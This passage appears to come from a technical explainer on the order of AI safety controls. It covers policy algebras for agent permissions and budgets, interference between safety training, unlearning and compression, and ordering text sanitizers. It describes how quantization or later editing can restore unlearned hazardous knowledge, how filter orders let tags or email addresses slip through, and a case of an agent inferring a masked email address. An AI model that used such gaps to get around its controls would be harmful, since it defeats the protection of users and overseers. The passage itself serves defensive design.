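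The order of purchases also matters because the evidence gate stores values it has admitted and later uses them as replacements. If it admits a wrong but plausible cost, a later "correction" can put that cost into another purchase. This happened an average of 14.7 times per run in the first workflow. Trusting a value only after three consecutive consistent records reduced the average to 0.2. In the second workflow, the average was only 1.83 before this change and some runs had no such errors, so the planned test, which required an improvement in every run, failed.

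Besanson explicitly does not claim that all single-pass systems are unsafe or that all corrections depend on order, and makes no claim about how often these failures occur in real companies. The experiment used public retail data with artificial errors and did not call a language model. The fixed order works for these two corrections, but with three or more, one correction might make an earlier one necessary again. Besanson leaves open when such a process would stop and whether it would always reach the same result. Newman's lemma connects these two questions for rewriting systems.

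### Combining limits before applying them

The order of controls can affect the result even when each control can only lower a payment. Suppose one control caps payments at 100 and another rounds them down to a multiple of 30. If the cap runs first, a payment of 120 becomes 100 and then 90. If the rounding runs first, the payment stays at 120, and the cap then lowers it to 100, which is not a multiple of 30.

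A system can avoid this order dependence by combining the limits before it changes the payment. The amounts that satisfy both limits are 0, 30, 60 and 90, and the largest is 90. It doesn't matter which limit the system reads first, because the intersection of two sets is the same either way.

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, use this idea to combine whole policies. Each policy specifies several things, and each has its own rule for combining. Suppose a company and one of its teams have these policies:

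| | Company | Team | Combined | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security profile | medium | high | high | stricter profile |
| Tools | search, email, pay | search, pay, delete | search, pay | intersection |
| Budget | 100 | 80 | 80 | minimum |
| Human approval | no | yes | yes | required if either requires it |
| Records to keep | cost | cost, approver | cost, approver | union |

The full version also combines the parts of memory an agent may use and the rules for saving its work before the budget runs out.

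Write a ⊗ b for the combination of policies a and b. The operation is *commutative*, meaning that a ⊗ b = b ⊗ a, and *associative*, meaning that (a ⊗ b) ⊗ c = a ⊗ (b ⊗ c). Together these two laws let the system swap any neighboring policies. If x is the combination of all the earlier ones, then

(x ⊗ a) ⊗ b = x ⊗ (a ⊗ b) = x ⊗ (b ⊗ a) = (x ⊗ b) ⊗ a.

Every order therefore gives the same result, as with filters that commute in pairs. The operation is also idempotent (a ⊗ a = a), so including the same policy twice does not change the result.

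Commutativity alone would not guarantee the same result in every order. Averaging two budgets is commutative, but averaging 100 and 80 gives 90, and averaging that with 60 gives 75. Averaging 80 and 60 first gives 70, and averaging that with 100 gives 85. Taking the minimum of the three budgets gives 60 in any order.

Tripathi and colleagues also prove that the combined policy is the least strict one that is at least as strict as both originals. A system that refused everything would also be order-independent, but it would be stricter than necessary.

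### Why a shared budget needs more than a minimum

When one agent delegates work to another, the algebra sets the second agent's budget to the smaller of its own limit and the first agent's remaining budget. Suppose the first agent has 100 left and calls three others at once, each with a limit of 80. Each receives a budget of 80, so together they could spend 240.

The paper therefore adds a rule that the total set aside for all the agents, including the first, can't exceed what the first agent has left. The system must reserve each amount in one uninterrupted step so that two agents can't claim the same money. This keeps the total within the limit, but if the system grants requests as they arrive, their order determines who gets the money. The first agent to ask might get 80 and the second only 20.

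Taking a minimum can't replace this rule because spending is not idempotent. Applying a limit of 80 twice still leaves a limit of 80, but spending 80 twice adds up to 160.

In the paper's experiment, the system intervened in 94.8% of 842 unsafe actions, compared with 67.1% for a simpler system that checked users' roles and a list of permitted tools. It also interfered with more safe actions, 4.2% against 2.1%, and completed fewer tasks, 86.9% against 90.7%. An intervention could be a refusal, a redirection or a request for approval. Most of the remaining failures came from missing or incorrect information, such as mislabeled documents, whereas the proofs assume this information is complete and correct. The experiment did not vary the order in which the system combined policies, so only the proof supports order independence.

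### Why text masking needs separate treatment

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a control placed between an agent and its tools. The owner of the data sets a policy, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow it. If the owner allows n records and the agent's policy allows 100, the system returns at most the smaller of the two numbers. It returns only records that meet the conditions in both policies, and only the fields that both allow.

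They prove three results, under stated conditions:

- The order in which the system lists the matching rules does not affect the resulting plan for handling a call.
- Adding a restriction can't make that plan more permissive.
- An agent's policy can't grant anything that the owner's policy withheld.

These results cover the order of rules within a stage. The stages themselves run in a fixed order. For example, the system selects records before it removes fields. An agent may be allowed to see only its own team's records, but not the field that names the team. If the system removed that field first, it could not select the right records.

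The conditions also rule out some interactions in advance. A rule that limits a number must specify which direction is stricter, since lowering a payment is a restriction but lowering a required deposit is not. When the system holds a call for human approval, the approval applies only to the exact call the person reviewed. Otherwise, a later control could add a fee to a payment of 100 that someone had already approved.

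Masking text is harder because there is usually no natural way to combine two masks into one that satisfies both. One mask might show the first four digits of an account number and another the last four, and neither output is a stricter version of the other. The system therefore sorts the masking rules by a fixed key and always applies them in that order. Complete redaction overrides partial masks, and the replacement text must not match any later masking rule.

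This makes the output independent of the order in which someone lists the rules, but the fixed order still affects what gets masked. If an operator who already masks email addresses adds a mask for names, and the fixed order puts the name mask first, `john.smith@ex.org` again becomes `[N]@ex.org`, so adding the mask exposes the domain. Millstone and colleagues therefore exclude pattern masks from their proof that adding restrictions can't make a plan more permissive.

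Tests of the complete system covered 3,621 trials with four language models. In the main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden action succeeded, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. In four trials, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format, which no order of masks would have prevented.

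Separate tests of the code covered the order of rules. The released prototype can also lower numbers in an agent's requests, but neither of its two supplied configurations can use this feature outside artificial tests, so the trials did not test a control like the payment cap.

### What these algebras cannot express

Neither algebra can express the 10% fee as a restriction, because a minimum never raises a number and the fee raises every payment. The fee is also not idempotent, since applying it twice to 100 gives 121 rather than 110. A system could calculate the fee first and then apply the combined limits to the total, but the designer would have to choose that order because the algebra does not determine it. Besanson's cost correction cannot be expressed as a restriction either, because the correct cost may be higher or lower than the faulty one and neither is "stricter".

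Exceptions are also difficult. Suppose the usual payment limit is 100, but managers may pay up to 500. Combining the two limits gives min(100, 500) = 100, so the exception has no effect. Someone has to write it into the original policy by setting the limit at 500 for managers and 100 for everyone else. Millstone and colleagues allow a policy's author to add new permissions, but their proof about added restrictions does not cover this.

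Policies can also contradict each other. If one permits purchases only from suppliers A and B, and another only from C and D, their intersection is empty, so the agent can't buy anything. This outcome is safe and doesn't depend on the order of the policies, but the company still needs supplies, so someone has to decide which policy to change.

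## Does order matter when defenses change the model itself?

Developers can also build a defense into a model by changing its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, make it forget someone's personal data, and then compress it to run on smaller hardware. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so swapping two steps can produce a different model.

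Unlike a good redactor, training rarely guarantees a result. Safety training lowers the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, but usually not to zero. The practical question is how much of one defense's improvement remains after the next step, and whether another order would have preserved more.

### Why the steps interfere

Suppose a model has a single weight of 4. Training step A moves the weight halfway toward 0, and step B moves it halfway toward 10. If A runs first, the weight goes from 4 to 2 and then to 6. If B runs first, it goes from 4 to 7 and then to 3.5. The results differ because the size of each step depends on the weight's value when the step begins.

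Real training works in a similar way. A *loss* measures how badly the model does at a task, and its *gradient* g shows how the loss changes with each weight. A training step subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) gives the approximate difference between the two orders for one step on each of two tasks. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* relates it to how each step changes the other's gradient:

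(weights after A, then B) − (weights after B, then A) ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

H is the *Hessian*, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. In the example, η is 0.5, both Hessians are 1, and the gradients at the starting point are 4 and −6. The formula gives 0.25 × (4 + 6) = 2.5, which is the difference between 6 and 3.5.

Halving the learning rate cuts this difference to a quarter, so the order of two tiny steps hardly matters. But the formula covers only one step per task, and a defense may take thousands. It also assumes that each step depends only on the current weights. Many training programs carry over information from earlier steps, which can add a larger difference, proportional to η, according to *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026).

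Compression interferes with unlearning in a simpler way. *Quantization* saves memory by rounding weights. Suppose it rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, and unlearning has just changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.28. Both values round to 0.3, so rounding erases the change. According to *QUAIL* (2026), some unlearning methods fail after quantization because they change the weights so little that many old and new values round to the same number. The compressed model can then recover what it was supposed to forget.

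### When compression undoes unlearning

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined this failure in models that had learned a set of BBC News articles and then unlearned them, in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. On average, these models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles. After quantization to 4 bits per weight, which allows at most 16 values before scaling, the figure was about 54%.

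Quantization also restored knowledge that the models were supposed to keep. With one unlearning method, it raised the score for knowledge to be forgotten from 28.9 to 50.1 and the score for knowledge to be kept from 34.2 to 47.7. Quantization would not normally improve a model, so these increases suggest that it partly reversed the unlearning, including the unintended loss of other knowledge.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by simulating the rounding during unlearning and changing only the layers most important for forgetting. In the same example, the score for forgotten knowledge after quantization fell to 28.3. The score for knowledge to be kept also fell, to 32.8, so the repair removed the accidental benefit of rounding.

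Some unlearning methods survive compression much better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the forgetting its method produced largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit models became somewhat less useful.

### Editing, unlearning and compression in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model, mainly on Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Editing replaced individual facts, unlearning aimed to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, and compression used either quantization or *pruning*, which sets some weights to zero.

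Let κ(j after i) be the score for change i, from 0 to 1, when change j comes after it. The study defines two measures:

- *Order sensitivity* is |κ(j after i) − κ(i after j)|, the difference that order makes to the score for i.
- *Order-free error* is 1 minus the better of the two scores, so it measures how far the best order falls short of a perfect score.

For example, the team combined MEMIT, a method for editing facts, with Wanda, a pruning method that removed 25% of the weights. Edit success was 0.70 when MEMIT ran first and 0.95 when Wanda ran first. The reported order sensitivity, calculated from unrounded scores, is 0.24, and the order-free error is 0.05. The paper's text and tables treat order-free error as a best case, but its printed formula takes the minimum of the two scores, which would give 0.30.

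That example probably exaggerates how much order usually matters for these two methods. When Wanda ran second, edit success was higher with 35% of the weights removed (0.85) than with 25%, although heavier pruning should do more damage. At 35%, edit success differed by only 0.01 between the two orders. At 25%, it also differed by no more than 0.01 on two other models, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B.

Other combinations had larger effects. In the table, LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, GPTQ and AWQ are quantization methods, and RMU and gradient difference are unlearning methods.

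| Combination | Measure | Compress last | Compress first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and Wanda, 55% pruned | Edit success | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| LoRA and Wanda, 45% pruned | Edit success | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning and GPTQ, 4 bits | Edit success | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| LoRA and AWQ, 4 bits | Edit success | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| RMU and GPTQ, 4 bits | Hazardous knowledge | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Gradient difference and Wanda, 25% pruned | Hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.52 |

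Higher is better for edit success. For hazardous knowledge, lower is better, and guessing scores 0.25.

Pruning generally worked better before editing. For quantization, GPTQ worked better after editing and AWQ worked better before it. Unlearning mostly worked better before compression.

However, the team compressed the "compress first" models twice. Most compression methods require developers to unpack a model before changing its weights, so the team compressed it again after editing or unlearning. This may explain why edits survived pruning better in that order. The second pruning may have removed mostly the same weights as the first, leaving the edit intact, but the team didn't test this.

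A general test of ability can miss these effects completely. In an experiment with MEMIT and Wanda, edit success differed by 0.24 between the two orders, but order sensitivity on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, was 0.00.

### When neither order works

Combining LoRA editing with gradient difference failed in both orders:

| Order | Edit success | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, then unlearn | 0.44 | 0.30 |
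| Unlearn, then edit | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Editing the model after unlearning brought its hazardous-knowledge score almost back to the original 0.58, even though the edits concerned ordinary facts. Editing first kept the score low but lost more than half of the edits. Neither problem occurred with RMU, a different unlearning method. LoRA's edit success was 1.00 in both orders, and the hazardous-knowledge score was about 0.30.

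Kolbeinsson and colleagues also tested whether such compatibility comes from changing separate layers. RMU normally changed layer 3 and MEMIT layers 4 to 8. When the team made them change overlapping layers, the order still hardly mattered. They concluded that compatibility depends more on making precise changes than on changing separate layers.

### Why results for pairs may not predict three steps

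The team tried all six orders of Wanda (pruning), RMU (unlearning) and MEMIT (editing). In their tests of pairs, unlearning worked better before pruning, and pruning worked better before editing, which suggests the order RMU, Wanda, MEMIT. On the base model, this order had the lowest edit success of the six, 93.0%. The reverse order had 99.5%, tied for the highest, and also had the lowest score for hazardous knowledge, 27.6%.

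The paper recommends compressing first, unlearning second and editing last. On the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B, that order gave 86.7% edit success and a score of 31.5% on hazardous knowledge, where lower is better. Editing first, pruning second and unlearning last improved these results to 94.6% and 27.0%, but the MMLU score was about three points lower. Similarly, adding a third quantum compiler pass sometimes reversed which order worked better for the other two.

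Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune*, propose a simpler rule for compression, which is to apply the weaker method first. They measure a method's strength by how much it harms performance on its own, so light pruning should come before 4-bit quantization. When they used one pruning method to remove 5% of the weights in Llama models, quantizing first made *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, about 50 points higher than pruning first. At 8 bits, the difference was only 0.001.

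They also found a case in which order made no difference. With light quantization, a method that prunes whole sections of the model removed the same sections in either order, so the final model was the same. With 4-bit quantization, the two orders gave different results. These experiments measured general performance, so they don't show whether the weaker-first rule protects unlearning or safety training.

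### Six defenses in 144 ordered pairs

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, published in May, tested pairs in which both steps were defenses. They used two methods for each of three risks:

- *Safety:* DPO trains a model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. CAT trains it to stay safe when someone slightly alters the numbers that represent a prompt.
- *Privacy:* NPO makes the answers to be forgotten less likely. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes them.
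- *Fairness:* Unbias unlearns stereotypes. Task-vector editing subtracts a weight change associated with bias.

The team used six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights. They first taught each model facts about invented authors so the privacy defenses had something to remove. Pairing each defense with the four that address other risks gives 24 ordered pairs per model, or 144 in total.

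Let S₁ be the risk that the first defense targets, with higher scores meaning more risk. M₀ is the original model, M₁ is the model after the first defense, and M₂ is the model after both. The *Relative Regression Rate* is

(S₁(M₂) − S₁(M₁)) / (S₁(M₀) − S₁(M₁)).

The rate measures how much of the first defense's improvement the second one undoes. On the smaller Llama model, DPO reduced the share of 404 harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer from 65.35% to 46.70%. RMU then raised it to 52.48%. The rate is 5.78/18.65, or 0.31, so RMU undid 31% of DPO's improvement. A rate of 1 would mean the second defense undid all of the improvement, and a negative rate would mean it reduced the first risk further.

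In 57 of the 144 pairs, the second defense reduced the risk it targeted but weakened the first defense's protection. This happened in 30 of the 48 pairs that began with a fairness defense, 18 of the 48 that began with a safety defense, and 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defense. Privacy protection may have held up best because none of the later defenses trained on the forgotten facts.

Some of these conflicts are tiny. In one, the privacy score rose only from 0.0309 to 0.0312. But in 31 of the 57, the second defense undid more than a tenth of the first one's improvement. In another 81 pairs, the second defense further reduced the risk that the first one targeted, so it helped more often than it hurt.

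CAT caused the most consistent damage. It weakened the earlier fairness defense in all 12 tests, undoing 19% to 72% of the improvement. CAT's learning rate was ten times the next highest, which may have contributed, but the experiment did not vary learning rates to test this.

The team trained each pair only once, so a small conflict could become an improvement in another run. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The results also may not hold for the much larger models that leading companies offer.

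### Comparing the finished models

Reversing a pair changes which risk the Relative Regression Rate measures, so the rate can't show by itself whether two defenses commute. For DPO followed by RMU on the smaller Llama model, the rate of 0.310 measures lost safety. In the reverse order, the rate of −0.058 measures a further improvement in privacy. The final scores allow a fairer comparison:

| Order | Final safety risk | Final privacy risk |
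|---|---|---|
| DPO, then RMU | 0.5248 | 0.0657 |
| RMU, then DPO | 0.5553 | 0.0358 |

Applying DPO before RMU produced the model with the lower safety risk, even though Meng and colleagues classify that order as a conflict. RMU undid part of DPO's improvement, but DPO achieved less when it ran after RMU. A developer might therefore prefer the "conflicting" order if harmful answers are the main concern, or the other order if privacy is. Each order had only one training run, so the differences in safety and privacy are both uncertain.

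CAT and Unbias provide a clearer example:

| Model | Unbias, then CAT: safety / fairness risk | CAT, then Unbias: safety / fairness risk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.323 / 0.232 | 0.253 / 0.036 |
| Llama 8B | 0.338 / 0.273 | 0.228 / 0.098 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.243 / 0.110 | 0.220 / 0.046 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.517 / 0.090 | 0.442 / 0.048 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.130 / 0.172 | 0.160 / 0.034 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.007 / 0.170 | 0.007 / 0.066 |

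Running CAT before Unbias gave lower fairness risk than the reverse order on all six models, and lower safety risk on the Llama and Gemma models. On Gemma 7B, this better order still counts as a conflict, because Unbias undid 41% of CAT's safety improvement. The conflict count is useful to a company that has already applied one defense and wants to add another, but it doesn't show which order is better if the company can still choose.

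### A possible cause inside the model

Meng and colleagues examined 11 of the pairs to see how the second defense affected the model's internal activity. They first looked for a pattern of activity associated with each risk. For safety, they subtracted the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then tested whether pushing the activity in the resulting direction changed how likely the model was to answer harmful requests.

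They then undid the first defense's change along that direction. If the risk rose again, the change was helping protect the model. Finally, they measured whether the second defense pushed the activity the same or the opposite way.

For each example x and relevant layer, let a be the first defense's change along the direction and b the second defense's change. The measure is

sum of ab / sum of a².

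If a is 2 and b is −1 throughout, the result is −0.5, which means the second defense canceled half of the first one's change. A positive result means the second defense reinforced the change.

The result was negative in all eight pairs where the first defense's protection weakened, and positive in the three where it didn't. On the smaller Llama model, it was −1.69 for DPO followed by RMU and 0.39 for the reverse order.

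However, the size of the measure did not reliably predict the damage. On the smaller Gemma model, NPO undid about 70% of DPO's safety improvement, although the measure was only −0.05. On the larger Qwen model, the measure was −1.32 when CAT followed NPO, but the model lost less than 5% of its privacy improvement. Opposing changes along these directions may therefore be one cause of conflicts, but they can't explain the size of the losses.

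### Protecting the first defense during later training

The team's remedy, *Conflict-Triggered Directional Retention* (CTDR), adds a penalty to the second defense's training to help preserve the first defense. The penalty applies when training pushes the model's activity against the first defense's change, and it grows with the size of that push. Changes in the same or unrelated directions carry no penalty.

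The team tested it on six pairs that had conflicted:

| Model and order | Regression rate without CTDR | With CTDR | Share of second defense's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B: DPO, then RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 1B: DPO, then NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2B: DPO, then NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B: CAT, then NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 7B: NPO, then CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
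| Qwen 7B: Unbias, then CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

CTDR removed the measured loss in every case, with little or no weakening of the second defense. This is promising, but the team chose pairs of defenses it had already analyzed and compared CTDR only with ordinary training. A simpler method, such as including some of the first defense's training examples in the second stage, might work just as well.

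CTDR also needs the model's internal activity from before and after the first defense. A company that downloads an already defended model may not have the earlier version. Even a company that trained the model would have to save that activity before adding the next defense.

The same research group had already found that a single defense often affects risks it doesn't target. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports statistically significant side effects in 77.1% of 166 tests, most of them harmful. In four cases, a similar amount of training on harmless material did not reproduce the increase in risk. At least in those cases, the damage seems to come from what the defense teaches, not from additional training in general.

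That earlier study also found that weak tests can fail to detect the damage. A model may look safer when asked directly for private data, yet reveal more under an attack designed to extract it. A developer who tests an old defense only with simple questions could therefore miss a conflict.

### Why earlier training still matters

The order of earlier training can affect how a model responds to later changes. In an experiment described in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained four versions of each model on the same four datasets, with the safety dataset at a different point in each version. They then applied the same unlearning procedure to remove the safety training, as an attacker might, and the results depended on when the model had received that training.

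This means unlearning can have different effects on two models trained on exactly the same data. A method that works on one may remove less of the targeted knowledge from the other, or damage more of its useful knowledge.

Tests run before a later round of training may not reveal the effect of order. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), putting safety text at the end of a model's initial training did not make it refuse more requests after it had learned to follow instructions. But the model kept much more of its refusal behavior through a later round of DPO or reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The effect appeared only when the safety text came last, and it faded when that text made up a smaller share of the initial training.

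The model refused more harmful requests, but it also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious. Safety training that survives later changes can therefore preserve a model's mistakes as well as its protections.

*Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar effect in training meant to improve a model's abilities. Models that had reached the same accuracy through different training methods responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning.

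## How can a stack be ordered and tested?

Comparing defenses built into a model's weights takes experiments, because training rarely guarantees anything about the result. Text filters often have guarantees, so an engineer can rule out many bad orders by reasoning from them, then run tests to find mistakes in that reasoning.

### Ordering by guarantees

The goal is an order in which no filter can break the guarantee of an earlier one. An engineer can look for it as follows:

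1. Write down each filter's guarantee precisely enough to test it, such as "the output contains no email address".
2. For every two filters j and k, work out whether k can turn a text that meets j's guarantee into one that doesn't. If it can, j must run after k.
3. Put first any filter that doesn't have to run after another. Cross it off and choose the next one from the remaining filters in the same way.

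If step 3 places every filter, the final text meets every guarantee. The output of any filter j meets j's guarantee, and no later filter can break that guarantee, because step 2 puts any filter that could do so ahead of j.

If step 3 gets stuck, some of the remaining filters form a *cycle*. In the simplest cycle, A must run after B and B must run after A, so no order satisfies both constraints. A stack with a cycle may still be safe, because step 2 covers every possible text and an earlier filter may already have removed the texts that would cause trouble.

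Writing down the guarantees takes care, because a filter's name can suggest a stronger guarantee than its developers give. In Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, the `strip_tags` function removes HTML tags. Django (2024) warns that there is "absolutely NO guarantee" that the function's output is safe to use as HTML, and tells developers to encode the output first. An engineer who wrote "contains no HTML" next to this function would be ordering the stack by a guarantee that Django doesn't give.

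Some checks also need information that a rewriter removes. A check for a banned user's email address, for example, has to run before a redactor that masks addresses. The engineer should add these constraints to the list before sorting.

### A normalizer, a stripper and a redactor

Suppose a stack contains three rewriters:

- The normalizer converts text to NFKC, the Unicode form that replaces variants such as wide digits with ordinary characters.
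- The stripper deletes tags until none remain. A tag here is `<`, one or more letters from A to Z in either case, and `>`.
- The redactor replaces every email address with `<EMAIL>`.

Each of them can break the guarantees of the other two:

| Filter | Leaves text unnormalized | Creates a tag | Creates an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizer | No | `﹤b﹥` becomes `<b>` | `ann＠ex.org` becomes `ann@ex.org` |
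| Stripper | Can join a letter to a separate accent | No | `ann@<b>ex.org` becomes `ann@ex.org` |
| Redactor | In rare cases | `ann@ex.org` becomes `<EMAIL>` | No |

The small angle brackets in the top row come from a rule by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them*. NFKC turns these brackets into ordinary ones, so an attacker can use them to get a tag past a filter that runs before the normalizer.

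The stripper and the redactor form a cycle. The stripper has to run before the redactor because removing tags can create an address, but it also has to run afterward because the redactor's labels are themselves tags. Running it last deletes every label, as a sanitizer can do with Presidio's `<PERSON>` labels.

Changing the label to `[EMAIL]` breaks this cycle. A tag can have only letters between its angle brackets, so a label with square brackets can't be part of one. The redactor can now run after the stripper without creating anything the stripper would delete.

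The new label also fixes the rare case in the table. Unicode has a combining slash that appears on top of the character before it, and normalization merges `>` and this slash into the single character ≯. If the slash came right after an address, replacing the address with `<EMAIL>` would put `>` next to the slash, and the text would no longer be normalized. The new label avoids this because square brackets don't merge with anything.

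With the new label, the remaining constraints are that the normalizer runs before the stripper and the stripper before the redactor, apart from the problem with accents. The input `ann﹤b﹥@ex.org` shows what happens in all six orders:

| Order | Delivered text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize, strip, redact | `[EMAIL]` | Safe |
| Normalize, redact, strip | `ann@ex.org` | Address leaks |
| Redact, normalize, strip | `ann@ex.org` | Address leaks |
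| Strip, normalize, redact | `ann<b>@ex.org` | Tag remains |
| Strip, redact, normalize | `ann<b>@ex.org` | Tag remains |
| Redact, strip, normalize | `ann<b>@ex.org` | Tag remains |

### The cycle with the normalizer

Even the best of these orders can break the normalizer's guarantee. Deleting a tag, like deleting an invisible character, can put an accent right after a letter. If a message contains `e<b>` followed by a separate accent, the stripper's output contains two characters that NFKC would combine into the single character é. The normalizer therefore has to run both before and after the stripper.

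The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) explains that, in all four normalization forms, joining two normalized strings can produce one that isn't normalized. Any piece cut from a normalized string is still normalized, so deleting a tag can cause a problem only where the text on either side of it meets.

The simplest repair is to run the normalizer twice, in the order normalize, strip, normalize, redact. The second run doesn't need another stripper after it, because it can't create new tags. The first run has already converted every small or wide angle bracket, and the stripper only deletes text, so the second run only combines or reorders accents where a deletion has joined two pieces of text. This can't produce a new angle bracket or an unaccented letter.

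This argument depends on the definition of a tag. If accented letters could also appear in tag names, an attacker could write `<e<b>` followed by a separate accent and `>`. The stripper would delete `<b>`, and the second normalization would turn what remains into `<é>`, which is a tag. The engineer would then have to repeat both filters until neither changes the text.

### Replacing instead of deleting

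Another way to break a cycle is to stop a filter from joining the text around what it removes. In a separate rule on modifying strings, SEI recommends replacing certain invalid characters with �, the Unicode replacement character, before any validation. If such a character splits a `<script>` tag, replacing it with � keeps the two halves apart, whereas deleting it would join them into a working tag.

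A stripper could do the same with tags. If the text were `e<b>` followed by an accent, replacing the tag with � would keep the letter and the accent apart. The text would stay normalized, so the normalizer would need to run only once.

Replacing a tag with � works better for browsers than for language models. SEI cites Unicode guidance that � usually causes no problems because it has no special meaning in programming languages and normally just makes a parser fail. However, a redactor that looks for complete addresses would miss `ann@�ex.org`, while a language model can probably still read it as an address. Deleting the tag and then redacting the joined address protects the address better.

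GitHub's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization* suggests replacing filters that delete multi-character patterns with ones that match single characters, if a well-tested library isn't available. A filter that deletes every `<` needs only one pass, because deleting characters can't create another `<`. But it turns "5 < 7" into "5 7", so it would be a poor choice for a chatbot that helps with mathematics or programming.

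### Repeating until nothing changes

If the engineer can't remove a cycle, the stack can rerun the filters until none of them changes the text. Every guarantee then holds, because the final text is an output of each filter.

The comparison has to come after each filter, not only at the end of a full pass. Suppose one filter converts text to NFC, which writes é as one character, and the next converts it to NFD, which writes it as two. If the text starts in NFD, each pass ends with the text it started with, but the output breaks the NFC filter's guarantee. Repeating the pass can't help because no text containing é can meet both guarantees, so the engineer has to drop one.

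Repetition always ends if the filters only delete, since every change makes the text shorter. Removing `<b>` from `<<b>b>` takes two passes, plus a third to confirm that nothing is left to remove. An encoder that turns `&` into `&amp;` would keep the loop running forever, because a second pass gives `&amp;amp;` and each further pass adds four more characters. The encoder therefore has to run once, after the loop ends.

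Decoders can be unsuitable for a loop even when repetition ends, because MITRE's advice against decoding the same input twice still applies.

Django's experience shows that repetition can be hard to make reliable. According to Django's *Security advisory*, the `remove_tags` function made only one pass, so text such as `<sc<script>ript>` could still leave a script tag behind. The `strip_tags` function has repeated its search since 2014, but Django's *Security releases issued*, from 2015, reports that this could cause an infinite loop because a bug in some versions of Python let the text grow with each pass.

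The 2015 fix returned the original input if the text grew. That ended the loop, but it could deliver text with all its tags intact. In a safety stack, rejecting the message would be better.

Repetition also lets an attacker waste computing time. If someone nests `<b>` inside itself 1,000 times, the text has only 3,000 characters, but a stripper that starts over after each pass needs 1,000 passes and reads about 1.5 million characters. In December 2024, Django fixed a similar problem in `strip_tags`, which some nested input made extremely slow. The function now raises an error if there may still be tags to remove after 50 passes. In May 2025, Django added another limit, for text with very many unclosed tags.

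For a fixed pattern such as `<b>`, a program can get the same result as repeated deletion while reading the input only once. It copies the text one character at a time and deletes the last three characters of the copy whenever they spell `<b>`.

A stack that repeats its filters should therefore limit the number of passes and reject any text that reaches the limit. The limit matters even more when a language model rewrites the text, since the model may keep changing a few words indefinitely.

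### Merging filters

Merging two filters removes the need to order them. Redaction tools do this when they find all matches in the original text before replacing any, and some compilers merge analyses that depend on each other's results.

In the worked example, the engineer could build normalization into the stripper. After deleting a tag, the merged filter would renormalize only the characters around the gap, using a method the Unicode Consortium describes to find them. The filter searches left from the gap for the nearest character that can start a combination and never attaches to the one before it, then searches right for the next such character. It normalizes everything from the first up to, but not including, the second. In `e<b>` followed by an accent and a space, that range contains only the `e` and the accent.

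Several normalizers are even easier to merge, because the Unicode Consortium states that any series of normalizations is equivalent to a single one. Running NFC and NFKC in either order gives the same result as NFKC alone, so an engineer who finds both in a stack can remove the NFC step. If a stack contains NFC and NFD, the one that runs last determines the form.

Merging takes more work than the other remedies. The new stripper needs Unicode data, and someone has to retest it whenever either half changes. An engineer often can't merge filters from different vendors, because their code isn't available.

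### Checking the final text again

The most general remedy is to put a check for every guarantee at the end of the stack and reject any text that fails. Since checks never change the text, every accepted message meets all the guarantees, even if the engineer overlooked a constraint.

These checks need little computation when the guarantee is simple. A program can usually tell whether text is normalized by looking up a property of each character, which gives "yes", "no" or "maybe". According to the Unicode Consortium, only a small percentage of strings get "maybe" and need a fuller test. Checks for tags and email addresses can reuse the patterns from the stripper and the redactor.

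The main drawback of a final check is unnecessary refusals. If the normalizer ran only once in the worked example, the check would reject a harmless message with a bold tag between a letter and its accent, whereas running the normalizer again would repair it. A final check therefore works best as a safeguard in a stack that is already well ordered, where it should almost never reject anything.

A final check that reuses the redactor's pattern will also miss any address the redactor misses, such as one in an unusual format. It can still catch addresses that other filters create or reveal.

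A classifier can take longer to rerun, but it may need to run both before a redactor, to judge the full message, and after it, to judge the text the model will receive. If the classifier always returns the same verdict for the same text, the second run is needed only for messages the redactor changed. For a classifier that takes 200 ms and a redactor that changes 1% of messages, this adds an average of 2 ms per message.

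### Using cost to order independent checks

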